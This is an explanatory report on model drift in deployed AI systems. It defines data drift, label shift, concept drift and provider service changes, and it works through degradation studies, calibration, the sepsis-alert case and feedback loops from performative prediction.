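# Model drift in deployed AI systems: how performance degrades and how the change is detected and located

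## What is model drift?

Model drift is a decline in a deployed AI system's performance caused by something that has changed since its developers built and tested it. The change may be in the system's inputs, in the relationship between those inputs and the correct outputs, or in the system itself. A spam filter that caught most junk mail a year ago but now misses much of it has drifted, even if nobody has touched its code. Researchers who study data streams have worked on the problem since the 1980s, mostly under the name "concept drift". Drift now also affects hosted language models such as ChatGPT, which run on the provider's computers and which the provider can change at any time.

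Drift is easy to miss because the system keeps running. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, describes "silent failures", in which a system stays available and returns technically valid responses while its predictions get worse. A tool that checks only for crashes and slow responses won't detect these failures.

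### Inputs, outputs and their joint distribution

A model is a function f, learned from past examples, that turns an input X into a predicted output f(X). The correct output is Y. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a chemical process, where X is a set of sensor readings at 2 p.m. on 2 January and Y is the true quality of the product at that moment. The developers know both X and Y for the training examples. Once the model is in use, they know only X when it makes a prediction, and they learn Y later or not at all.

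The examples come from a joint distribution P(X,Y), which gives the probability of each combination of input and correct output. It factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

P(X) is how often each input occurs. P(Y|X) is the probability of each correct output given the input, and this is the relationship that f is supposed to capture. P(Y) is how often each correct output occurs, and P(X|Y) describes what the inputs look like for a given correct output. A model trained on past cases works as expected only so long as new cases come from roughly the same P(X,Y). The names for departures from it follow the factors:

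- *Data drift* is a change in P(X). If P(Y|X) stays fixed meanwhile, the usual term is *covariate shift*.
- *Label shift* is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same.
- *Concept drift* is a change in P(Y|X).

Gama and colleagues illustrate all of these with a model that sorts property news into relevant and irrelevant articles for one reader. The reader wants a new apartment, so news about dwelling houses is relevant and news about holiday homes is not. Data drift occurs when a new editor arrives and the writing style changes but the reader's interests do not. Label shift occurs when a crisis brings more articles on dwelling houses and fewer on holiday homes, which increases the share of relevant articles. Concept drift occurs when the reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday, so holiday homes become relevant and dwelling houses irrelevant. This last change cannot be detected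 from the articles alone, because they are the same as before.

The categories overlap because, as Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022) point out in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, a change in any one of the four distributions forces a change in at least one other. Label shift, for example, can also change P(Y|X). Suppose that the word "garden" appears in 60% of relevant articles and 20% of irrelevant ones, and that 20% of all articles are relevant. By Bayes' rule, an article containing "garden" then has a 43% chance of being relevant (0.12 divided by 0.28). If the crisis raises the relevant share to 50%, that chance rises to 75% (0.30 divided by 0.40). P(Y|X) has changed even though the reader's taste and the style of each kind of article have stayed the same.

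So label shift, strictly defined, also changes P(Y|X). It still deserves a separate name because P(X|Y) stays the same under label shift but generally changes under other kinds of concept drift. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) bases a check on this difference, testing P(X|Y) separately within each outcome class. The check needs enough cases with known outcomes in every class, and these are often hard to get.

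### A changed world and a changed system

All of this takes f as fixed. Average performance at time t in fact depends on three things, each of which can carry its own time subscript:

performance at t = average of score(f_t(X), Y), where X follows P_t(X) and Y follows P_t(Y|X)

P_t(X) and P_t(Y|X) come from the world, while f_t comes from whoever runs the system. A team that runs its own model normally knows when f changes, because it makes the change. The limiting case is a *locked model*, which the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, defines in its glossary as one that gives the same output each time for the same input and does not change with use. If a locked model gets worse, the cause must be in the data.

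*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how providers of hosted language models update weights (the learned numbers inside a model), safety policies and serving infrastructure without changing the endpoint, the address to which a customer's software sends its requests. In this report, a *service change* is any such alteration. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) divides these alterations into "version drift", where the model behind an identifier stays the same but the provider delivers it differently, and "product drift", where the provider replaces or removes the model. The customer's own staff can also cause a service change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists edits to prompt templates and to the collection of documents that a system searches before it answers. These edits may not appear as code changes in the host application.

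There is reasonable evidence that the behaviour of hosted models changes over time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences on several tasks. It also cites Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

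The same version of a language model often gives different answers to the same question, so f is better thought of as a distribution over outputs than as a function with one output per input. Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured how often a version's answer changed when it was asked the same question again, and got figures of 2.8% and 7.0%. Showing that the service has changed therefore requires a shift across many questions that is larger than this ordinary variation, not just two different answers to one question.

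In principle, replaying stored inputs can distinguish a change in the system from a change in the world, because outside events don't affect how a fixed, self-contained model answers a saved question, only whether the answer is correct. If an election changes who governs a country, the model's old answer about who governs it becomes wrong even though the model hasn't changed.

A fault in the data pipeline can count as a changed input or a changed system, depending on where one draws the system's boundary. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025) distinguishes "natural" drift, which comes from users or markets, from "unnatural" drift, which comes from errors such as mismatched data formats. If a supplier switches its temperature feed from Celsius to Fahrenheit, a reading of 30, which used to mean a hot day, now means a freezing one. Both P(X) and P(Y|X) change for the recorded numbers, even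 though the weather and the model stay the same. The remedy is to repair the feed rather than retrain the model.

### Patterns over time

The same change can happen in different ways, and the standard examples come from Gama and colleagues. Drift is *abrupt* when a plant replaces a sensor with one that has a different calibration. It is *incremental* when a sensor slowly wears out and the data pass through many intermediate states. *Gradual* drift, in a narrower sense than the everyday word, means that the old and new states alternate for a while, as when the property reader turns to holiday homes but keeps going back to dwelling houses. In *recurring* drift, an earlier state returns. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) gives the example of spending that rises each holiday season.

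Authors do not consistently distinguish gradual drift from incremental drift. Khan and Sadaoui give slowly degrading machinery as an example of gradual drift, though Gama and colleagues would presumably call it incremental, and Bayram and colleagues note that some researchers treat incremental drift as a subtype of gradual drift. The difference still matters in practice. During gradual drift, a batch of recent cases mixes the old and new states, so its average understates the difference between them. During incremental drift, each week may look almost exactly like the week before, so the change is visible only in comparison with a much older period. When drift is recurring, a model retired last year may suit current conditions better than one trained on last month's data.

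Drift must last longer than a single odd reading. Bayram and colleagues report a proposal to define drift as a change whose new state lasts for at least two time points. This condition is weak, but it excludes momentary noise. Many adaptive methods assume abrupt changes that never recur, according to Gama and colleagues, but real data often mix the four patterns. Service changes can take the same forms. A provider that switches every customer at once causes an abrupt change, one that moves traffic to a new version in stages causes something like gradual drift, and a rollback brings the old behaviour back.

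### What authors mean by "model drift"

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes common terminology in the field of AI monitoring as "nascent", and "model drift" is a good example. The document draws on three workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held in 2025 and on its review of 87 papers.

Holdsworth, Belcic and Stryker (2024) of IBM, in *What is model drift?*, define model drift as degraded performance. They also write that a high population stability index, which measures how far a feature's distribution has moved, "indicates the presence of model drift", although by their own definition a moved distribution is only a possible cause. Other sources use the term differently. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI for Medical AI Ethics Policy* gives it as a synonym for concept drift. *AI Assurance*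 (2026) applies it to changes in behaviour after a provider's quiet updates. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) uses "model drift failures" for shifts in a language model's outputs without a weight update visible to the deploying team, whether they come from provider updates, new kinds of input or overlong prompts.

Related terms are hardly clearer. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, call any change in P(X,Y) concept drift, which includes a change in the inputs alone, such as the new editor's prose style. Gama and colleagues define the term just as broadly, and call a change in P(Y|X) "real concept drift". *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* defines data drift as underperformance caused by mismatched data, which leaves no name for a harmless change in inputs. It also includes "setting drift", where a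 model moves to a place unlike the one that supplied its training data. A hospital model can therefore perform badly on its first day at a new site. This mismatch is not a change over time, although the same mathematics describes it.

In this report, *model drift* means a loss of performance, whatever the cause. It is also called "performance drift" or "model degradation". Data drift, label shift, concept drift and service change are possible causes, but any of them can occur without a loss of performance. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) defines data drift and concept drift as this report does, but calls a change in P(X) "feature drift". Anyone who receives a "model drift" alert from a commercial tool should check whether the tool measured performance or only a distribution.

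### The vocabulary of monitoring

The most direct evidence of drift comes from scoring a model's outputs against *labels*, the correct answers for each case, also called "ground truth". A label may come from a later event, such as a borrower's default, or from an expert's judgement. Sometimes only a stand-in is available. For example, health researchers may use readmission within 30 days in place of an outcome at 90 days. *Label delay* is the time between a prediction and the arrival of its label, which can be a full year for a model that predicts default within a year. Many systems never receive good labels, and Rao and colleagues list the lack of high-quality ground truth among the barriers to monitoring.

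The *baseline* is the period or dataset with which monitors compare current behaviour. Choosing it takes judgement, since a baseline from an unusual month will make ordinary months look like drift. A single case carries too little information about a distribution, so monitors group cases into *time windows*, such as the last thousand requests or the last week. Short windows show a recent change sooner because they mix in fewer older cases, but their measurements fluctuate more.

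Two windows never match exactly, so the monitor uses a *hypothesis test* to decide whether the difference is too large to attribute to chance. The null hypothesis is that both windows come from the same distribution. The monitor computes a statistic that measures how much they differ, and it raises an alarm if a difference that large would be improbable under the null hypothesis. With a threshold of 5%, about one test in twenty will raise an alarm even when nothing has changed.

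A *false alarm* is an alert raised when nothing has changed. Thirty independent daily tests at a 5% significance level have a 79% chance of producing at least one. Given enough data, a test will also detect real data drift that has no effect on performance, and an operator who cares only about performance will consider that alert false too. *Detection delay* is the time between the change and the alarm. For a given test and amount of data, a stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but a longer delay, and detection methods differ largely in how they balance the two.

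For the many models that output a probability, performance includes *calibration*, which is how closely those probabilities match observed frequencies. In the FDA's example, if a well-calibrated model gives patients a 20% probability of breast cancer, about 20 in 100 of them have it. A model can lose calibration and still rank patients well. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* reports this for a thyroid-cancer model that its developers tried on patients from a different location. The model's AUC, the probability that a patient who has the outcome gets a higher score than one who does not, was high, at close to 0.90, but only about 61 events occurred for every 100 the model predicted. A monitor that tracked only ranking would have raised no alarm, and a clinic that treated everyone above a fixed level of risk would probably have treated too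 many people.

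## How do changes in data or in the input-output relationship lower performance?

A model's average performance depends on which cases it receives and on how well it does on each kind of case. To separate the two, let ℓ be a loss function, which assigns a penalty to each prediction. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and its average is the error rate. The expected loss at time t is then

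L_t = Σ_x P_t(x) R_t(x), where R_t(x) = Σ_y P_t(y|x) ℓ(f(x), y)

R_t(x) is the average loss on cases with input x. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) calls this the conditional risk. Data drift changes the weights P_t(x). Concept drift changes P_t(y|x) and therefore R_t(x). Label shift usually changes both P_t(x) and R_t(x). A service change replaces f, so it can also change R_t(x).

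### A worked example

Suppose a model is 95% accurate on group A and 70% accurate on group B, and 80% of its cases come from group A. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. The table shows how overall accuracy changes when the mix of cases or the accuracy on group A changes.

| Situation | Share of A / B | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80 / 20 | 95% | 70% | 90% |
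| More cases from B | 50 / 50 | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |
| Changed relationship in A | 80 / 20 | 85% | 70% | 82% |
| Fewer cases from B | 95 / 5 | 95% | 70% | 93.75% |

The move to a 50/50 mix and the changed relationship in group A lowered accuracy by almost the same amount. Counting the cases from each group would reveal the new mix but not the changed relationship, and without labels nobody could detect the resulting drop in accuracy.

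In the last row, data drift improves performance. Lu and colleagues note that some authors call a change in P(X) alone "virtual drift" because it doesn't move the decision boundary. The name is a little misleading, since accuracy falls by 7.5 points with the 50/50 mix even though the boundary stays the same. A change in P(Y|X) can also raise accuracy, although Lu and colleagues write that it lowers it. If outcomes that the model already predicts become more common in group B, its accuracy there will rise.

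The example treats all cases in a group as equally hard. In practice group A might contain both easy and hard cases, and a larger share of hard ones would lower accuracy on A without any concept drift.

### When both change at once

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, write the change in loss between a baseline period 0 and a later period 1 as an exact sum:

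L_1 − L_0 = Σ_x [P_1(x) − P_0(x)] R_0(x) + Σ_x P_1(x) [R_1(x) − R_0(x)]

The sum over P_1 − P_0 is the effect of changed inputs, and the sum over R_1 − R_0 is the effect of a changed relationship. Suppose the mix moves to 50/50 and accuracy on group A also falls to 85%. Overall accuracy drops from 90% to 77.5%. The formula attributes 7.5 points of this drop to the inputs and 5 to the relationship. If we instead change the relationship before the mix, the relationship accounts for 8 points and the inputs for 4.5. Both calculations are correct, so when both factors have changed, there is no unique answer to how much of the drop is due to data drift.

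New kinds of input cause a further difficulty. If a kind of case never occurred in the baseline period, there is no baseline loss with which to compare it. Cai and colleagues therefore compare the two relationships only on a shared distribution, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both periods:

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

Here p and q are the old and new input distributions. In the two-group example, this method attributes 6.8 points to the relationship and 5.7 to the inputs, a split between the other two answers. Real data has many input dimensions, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. They count cases it cannot classify confidently as shared.

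A model that predicts whether a person has a job was 70% accurate in West Virginia, which supplied its training data, and 61% accurate in Maryland. If accuracy fell because Maryland has more of the kinds of people for whom the model was already less accurate, its developers can give such people more weight in the West Virginia data. If similar people have different chances of employment in the two states, the developers may need new labels or additional features. If Maryland has groups that hardly appear in West Virginia, surveying those groups would help most.

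An overall average can also hide a large drop in performance on a small group. If accuracy on group B drops from 70% to 60% with the original mix of groups, overall accuracy drops only from 90% to 88%. Singh and colleagues make the same point with a hypothetical model that predicts hospital readmission with 85% accuracy at one hospital and 83% at another. Their method tests whether loss has risen by more than a chosen amount in any subgroup above a chosen size.

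### The sepsis alert

Many US hospitals use a model from Epic Systems, a supplier of medical records software, to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. They attribute the alerts to changes in patients' demographic characteristics during the COVID-19 pandemic, which is data drift, and add that the shift "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis", which is concept drift.

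As a made-up example, suppose that 30% of feverish patients without COVID-19 have bacterial sepsis, but only 5% of feverish patients with COVID-19 do. If COVID-19 emerges and spreads until half of all feverish patients have it, the chance that a feverish patient has bacterial sepsis falls from 30% to 17.5%. For a model that receives temperature but not COVID-19 status, this is concept drift. For a model that also receives the COVID-19 test result, it is data drift, because the chance of sepsis given both inputs has not changed, though such a model would have had no COVID-19 cases to learn from. Whether a change counts as data drift or concept drift depends partly on what the developers chose to record.

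*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after it. The number of patients in the hospitals fell from 10,159 to 6,634, yet sepsis alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 a day. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

Wong and colleagues point out that cancelled elective surgery and sicker remaining patients can explain the higher share. Cancellations alone cannot explain all of it, because even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the share would have reached only about 14%, and the number of alerts would not have risen. The extra 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were new or sicker. Many of these patients were gravely ill, so some of the alerts may have been right. The evidence is strong that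 the inputs changed and that staff had many more alerts to deal with. It seems plausible that the model also became less accurate, but the study did not measure accuracy, and the claim rests mostly on the hospital's judgement. One of the letter's authors chairs the committee that made the decision.

### Upstream data faults

Real data pipelines have faults like the switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit described earlier. The *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, by Finlayson and colleagues, collects medical examples. In one, a model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly got worse when the data management software changed from CareVue to MetaVision. The new software recorded the same measurements slightly differently, and the researchers restored performance by modifying the inputs.

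Changes in coding rules can have a similar effect. When US insurers switched from the ICD-9 list of standard diagnoses to ICD-10, the recorded prevalence of one in six diagnostic categories immediately changed by more than 20%. New sepsis codes and payment rules from the US agency that runs Medicare led to a 2.8-fold increase in recorded severe sepsis almost immediately, while recorded mortality among these patients fell. If a sepsis model's developers take their labels from such codes, a rule change redefines the correct answer, and an unchanged model may score worse even though it is no worse at recognising the disease as originally defined.

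Models can also depend on habits that people don't think of as data. Finlayson and colleagues cite a finding that for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the time a doctor ordered the test mattered more to a predictive model than the result. If a hospital started ordering such a test routinely for every patient, their risk scores could rise even though their health hadn't changed.

It is hard to predict which changes will matter. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* reports that an upgrade to high-sensitivity troponin tests at two hospitals in 2015 caused no data shift. This is surprising because older troponin tests were positive almost only after a heart attack, while the newer ones are positive in many other conditions, which should make the upgrade risky for a model that uses the result. At another hospital, a data shift did follow from changes in the number of BNP and D-dimer tests,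 which doctors use to look for heart failure and blood clots. The troponin finding suggests that the inputs stayed similar, but it does not rule out a change in what a positive test implies.

Data can also arrive late or not at all. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four unmodified AI systems at one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Missing inputs, delays and changes in feature availability explained an additional 21% to 28% of the variation in one measure of calibration, compared with 5% to 7% for changes in the patient population. In two of the systems, missing data increased most for recent vital signs, unfinished laboratory tests and incomplete notes, which a model needs to judge a patient's current state. These are associations from only four systems, and Kopanitsa does not present them as proof of cause.

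Faulty labels can harm the next version of a model if it is retrained on them. *Self-Healing Machine Learning* (Rauba, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sensor fault that corrupts 80% of the labels in a single batch. A model retrained on that batch performs worse than one left unchanged.

### Good ranking with wrong probabilities

Drift can worsen a model's calibration while the model still ranks cases well, as in the thyroid-cancer model described earlier. Suppose a new treatment halves every patient's odds of a heart attack. A risk of 50% falls to 33%, and a risk of 20% falls to 11%. The patients remain in the same order, so the AUC barely changes, but every probability from the old model is too high. The loss formula above reflects this error if ℓ is, for example, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The formula does not apply directly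 to the AUC, which is not an average over single cases.

In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) fitted a score to a 2015 survey of US high-school students and applied it unchanged to four later surveys. Its AUC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, but it overestimated risk in 2017, 2019 and 2023. In 2017, students reported only about 82 attempts for every 100 that the score predicted.

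Ma and colleagues also separated the effect of the change in inputs from that of the change in the relationship. By 2023 the students' answers had shifted towards higher risk, which would have raised the rate of attempts by 1.9 percentage points if the 2015 relationship had still held. The change in the relationship lowered the rate by 1.0 point. The actual rate therefore rose by only 0.9 points, and anyone who tracked it alone would have missed the two larger changes. Some of this may be an artefact of the survey, since in 2023 the response rate fell to 35% and students answered on tablets instead of paper.

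Wrong probabilities matter most when people add them up or compare them with a fixed threshold. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed. Its AUC was 0.860 on its training data from 2016 and 2017 and averaged 0.875 over the next six years, so it ranked patients slightly better, but its average daily bed error rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Good ranking does not prevent this, because a bed forecast adds up the patients' probabilities and small errors in the same direction accumulate. If a model overestimates the risk of 250 patients by three percentage points each, the forecast is 7.5 beds too high. The comparison probably exaggerates the deterioration, though, because a model's average error on its own training data is usually close to zero.

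### Feedback loops

A model's predictions also change the data it later receives when people act on them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions *performative*. In its main example, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts similarly change which roads drivers take, and people who know how a system scores them may change their behaviour to get a better score.

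They write D(θ) for the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from using a model with parameters θ. The *performative risk* is the model's expected loss on the data that it helps to create:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ), where Z = (X, Y) follows D(θ)

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show how predictions can change the outcomes they predict, and the same equations can describe a simplified bank. X is +1 for applicants with a poor credit record and −1 for the rest. The model predicts a default probability of 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where ε measures how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, 70% of applicants with poor records default before the bank uses any model. A model trained on these cases predicts 70%, the bank raises their interest rates, and 75% default. After retraining, the model predicts 75% and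 the default rate rises to 76.25%.

Each round of retraining sets the new θ to μ + ε times the old one, so the process settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε), where both the prediction and the default rate are about 76.7%. Perdomo and colleagues call this *performative stability*. The model now accurately predicts a default rate that it helped to raise. Performative risk is instead lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), where the model predicts a 90% default rate and 80% of these applicants default. The prediction is too high, but the average squared error is lower (0.170 against 0.179) because the outcomes have become easier to predict. A bank that minimised performative risk would thus push more of these applicants into default.

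Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with no flat parts) and if small changes in the model cause only small enough changes in the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of later work, reports that retraining can also converge with neural networks, and describes a variant that limits how much the model changes each time. The original theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data, so it leaves out the external changes described earlier, which a real bank would face along with the changes caused by its own model.

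### When success looks like failure

A model's measured performance can also fall because people act on its predictions. Suppose a hospital model gives 100 patients a 40% risk of death, which is correct for ordinary care. Staff give extra treatment to everyone with a predicted risk above 30%, and this halves their risk, so 20 of the 100 die instead of 40. The model now appears to have overestimated their risk by a factor of two, and the share of its warnings followed by a death has fallen from 40% to 20%, even though it correctly predicted the risk without extra treatment.

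Retraining on these records would be harmful. The new model would estimate a 20% risk for such patients, which is below the threshold, so staff would stop the extra treatment and 40 would die. The next retraining would restore the 40% estimate, and staff would resume the treatment. This cycle would never settle, because a small change in the score across the threshold causes a large change in outcomes. The convergence theorem does not cover such jumps.

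*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023) used intensive-care data and models of death and acute kidney injury to simulate three situations: retraining a model after use, introducing one model after another, and acting on one model's predictions while a second is also running. According to ACP Internist's summary, *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), such models may impair their own function and that of other models. A kidney model can affect a mortality model because treatment that prevents kidney injury also changes who dies. Because these are simulations, they show that the effect can occur but not how large it is in working hospitals. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, a plan for updating a model already in clinical use, predicts the same problem for that model.

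Vaid, who co-wrote the simulation study, recommends in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* that health systems track which patients a model's predictions have affected. If a model predicted 40 deaths and 20 occurred, an evaluator without that record cannot tell whether the treatment worked or the model was wrong from the start.

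## How often do deployed models degrade, and how fast?

No reliable figure exists for the share of deployed models that degrade. Degradation appeared in 91% of cases in the best-known study and 9.7% in another large study, but neither sample was representative of systems in use. Most of the evidence comes from *retrospective replay*, in which researchers simulate deployment by training a model on old records and testing it on later ones. Replay is a good way to measure how fast models degrade because the labels already exist, but it leaves out most of what happens to a working system, including repairs, outages and people acting on the predictions.

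### Two meanings of degradation

Estimates of degradation can differ a lot depending on whether researchers compare an old model with its own past performance or with a new model. In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers based on GPT-2, an early language model, to tell from a US politician's tweet whether the politician was a Republican or a Democrat. The classifier trained on 2015 tweets had an F1 score of 91.4 on tweets from 2015 and 48.4 on tweets from 2020. F1 penalises both missed cases and false positives, and its maximum here is 100.

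The score fell by 43 points. But a classifier trained on tweets from 2020 scored only 78.0 on tweets from the same year, so the task itself had apparently become harder. Retraining would have recovered about 30 of the 43 points. An operator deciding whether to retrain needs that 30-point figure, although users experience the whole fall. Below, *staleness* means how far a model scores below a newly trained one.

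### The 91% figure

The figure comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), in which Vela, Sharp and colleagues compared each model's performance with its own earlier performance. They tested four standard kinds of model (ridge regression, random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network) on 32 datasets. Fifteen datasets recorded flight delays at US airports, 11 recorded closing stock prices, four recorded delays before patients' examinations at outpatient facilities, and two recorded the weather in Basel.

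Their ageing test simulates 20,000 deployments. Each simulation picks a random date t₀, trains a model on the year before it, and tests the model on data from dT days later. The result is a ratio of mean squared errors (MSE):

E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

A ratio of 2 means the squared error has doubled since training. Vela and colleagues plotted the median and the 25th and 75th percentiles of this ratio against the model's age, and reported degradation in 91% of the 128 model-dataset pairs. They do not state how large or how long-lasting a rise in error had to be to count as degradation. The patterns they describe include sudden failure after a long period of good performance, errors that rise and fall with the seasons, and a stable median with a widening spread.

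The 128 pairs are also much less varied than their number suggests, because 26 of the 32 datasets cover airports or stocks, and a single storm or market crash can affect many of them at once. Squared error is a further problem for stocks. If a share price doubles and the model's percentage error stays the same, the squared error in dollars quadruples, unless the researchers rescale the prices. On the other hand, Vela and colleagues excluded datasets with missing records or abrupt changes, which are two common causes of degradation.

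The 91% figure therefore applies only to these datasets and this test, and is not a failure rate for deployed AI in general. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites the study, along with one other, for the claim that most clinical models lose substantial effectiveness within years, but none of the study's 32 datasets involves a diagnosis or a patient's outcome.

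Comparisons within a dataset are more informative. On one dataset, ridge regression stayed accurate, while a neural network did well for about a year and then deteriorated sharply. A neural network trained on three months of weather data had a stronger yearly cycle of errors, with higher peaks, than one trained on a full year. A short trial after deployment could easily fall in a low-error part of such a cycle.

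### One-year-old models in health insurance

Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, used the records of over 1.6 million patients, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, to predict 242 outcomes over the next three months, such as a first diagnosis of diabetes, an abnormal laboratory result or a colonoscopy. To measure staleness, they trained one model for each outcome and year on that year's data and another on the previous year's, then tested both on that year's patients. They counted a task as shifted if the newer model's AUC was higher by more than 0.01 and the difference was statistically significant.

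By this standard, 98 of 1,010 tasks (the 9.7%) shifted between 2015 and 2020. Sixty-two of the 98 were in 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted routine care. Each year had at most 242 tasks, so at least a quarter of that year's tasks shifted, compared with fewer than 5% in earlier years. Before 2020, then, a model one year out of date usually ranked patients about as well as a new one. The study does not show that a five-year-old model would too, because losses of 0.008 a year would each count as stable but add up to 0.04 over five years.

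Some of the earlier shifts came from changes in record-keeping. Laboratories changed the formula they used to estimate kidney function, and results moved from one code to another. When Ji and colleagues merged the six codes into one outcome, the 2017 and 2018 models both had an AUC of about 0.91 on the 2018 data.

They also tried the more usual method, which compares an old model's score this year with its score last year. It flagged 72 tasks, including 35 where their own test found no shift, and missed 61 of the 98 tasks that their test identified. For colonoscopies in 2020, the old model's AUC rose, so this comparison showed no problem, even though a new model did much better.

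In the same study, Ji and colleagues trained decision trees to find groups of patients on whom the old model did worse than the new one, and confirmed the results on separate data. They found such a group in 93.0% of tasks. This is good evidence that an average can hide worse performance for some patients, but a search through more than 15,000 features will often find such a group. The trees could also use the outcome to define a group (for example, people aged 45 to 50 who turn out to have cancer), so a clinic could not always identify these patients in advance.

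### Is concept drift more common than data drift?

Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, examined 169 cases in which a model lost more than 8 percentage points of accuracy when they moved it from one population to another. The models used tabular data, mainly from the US census and traffic records. To divide each loss between changed inputs and a changed relationship, Liu and colleagues used the shared-distribution method of Cai and colleagues described earlier. In 87.2% of the cases, the change in P(Y|X) accounted for more than half of the loss. (The paper's introduction gives 80%.)

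When Liu and colleagues applied a model trained on New York taxi journeys to Bogotá, accuracy fell by 16.1 points. Their method attributed the whole drop to a change in P(Y|X), the relationship between the inputs and the outcome. They suspect that missing features cause such changes. A census table, for example, does not record every economic and political condition that affects income, and these conditions differ between places. They expect less concept drift in image and language tasks, where the input usually contains most of what a person needs to label it. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last revised in 2025), an expanded version of the study, covers eight datasets and 172 pairs of populations, and changes in P(Y|X) are again the most common.

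Almost all of these comparisons are between places, however. Liu and colleagues highlight only one natural comparison over time, in which they applied a model of public health coverage from 2010 to data from 2017. Its accuracy fell by 6.4 points, and concept drift accounted for only 13% of the loss. The evidence that concept drift dominates is therefore fairly strong when a model is moved to a new place, but very thin when it is used in the same place over time.

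Ji and colleagues found both kinds of drift. Concept drift occurred in 2019, when the share of heart-failure patients who received an inpatient consultation fell from 7.5% to 1.8%, which they attribute to a change in what Medicare paid for. In 2020, the frequency of 781 features changed as patients avoided clinics and used telemedicine. They did not calculate how much of the total loss in performance came from each kind.

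### How fast language dates

Luu and colleagues devised a temporal-degradation score to compare the speed of ageing across eight language tasks. If S(t′→t) is the score of a model trained on data from period t′ and tested on period t, they compute

D(t′→t) = −[S(t′→t) − S(t→t)] × sign(t′ − t)

For a model older than the test data, D is the shortfall written as a negative number. Models trained on later data usually do worse too, but their shortfall is written as a positive number, so the points lie near a rising straight line. The slope of that line is the loss per period, and the final score averages the slopes over all test periods. Suppose models trained in 2018, 2019 and 2020 score 60, 70 and 78 on a test from 2020. The values of D are −18, −8 and 0, and the slope is 9 points a year.

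The real scores ranged from 0.26 for predicting the star rating of a Yelp review to 7.72 for predicting a politician's party from a tweet. At those rates, a model would lose about one point over five years on the first task and about 40 on the second. Identifying which news outlet published an article scored 5.46, though Luu and colleagues grouped the news into two-year periods and note that such choices affect the score. Classifying names in tweets as people, organisations or places scored only 0.96, so tasks that use the same kind of text can degrade at very different rates.

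Label shift explains part of the politicians' result. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in the 2015 data, and by 2020 the reverse was true. Training the underlying language model on unlabelled tweets from 2020 raised the old classifier's score only slightly, from 48.4 to 50.8, while new labels helped far more.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) isolated the effect of a language model's age on its performance. They trained two models of the same design on equal amounts of text. One model's training text ended in September 2017, while the other's included documents from 2018 and 2019. They then tested both on the same unseen documents from those two years. Comparing the two models controls for differences between months, since some months have longer or harder documents that would make any model look worse.

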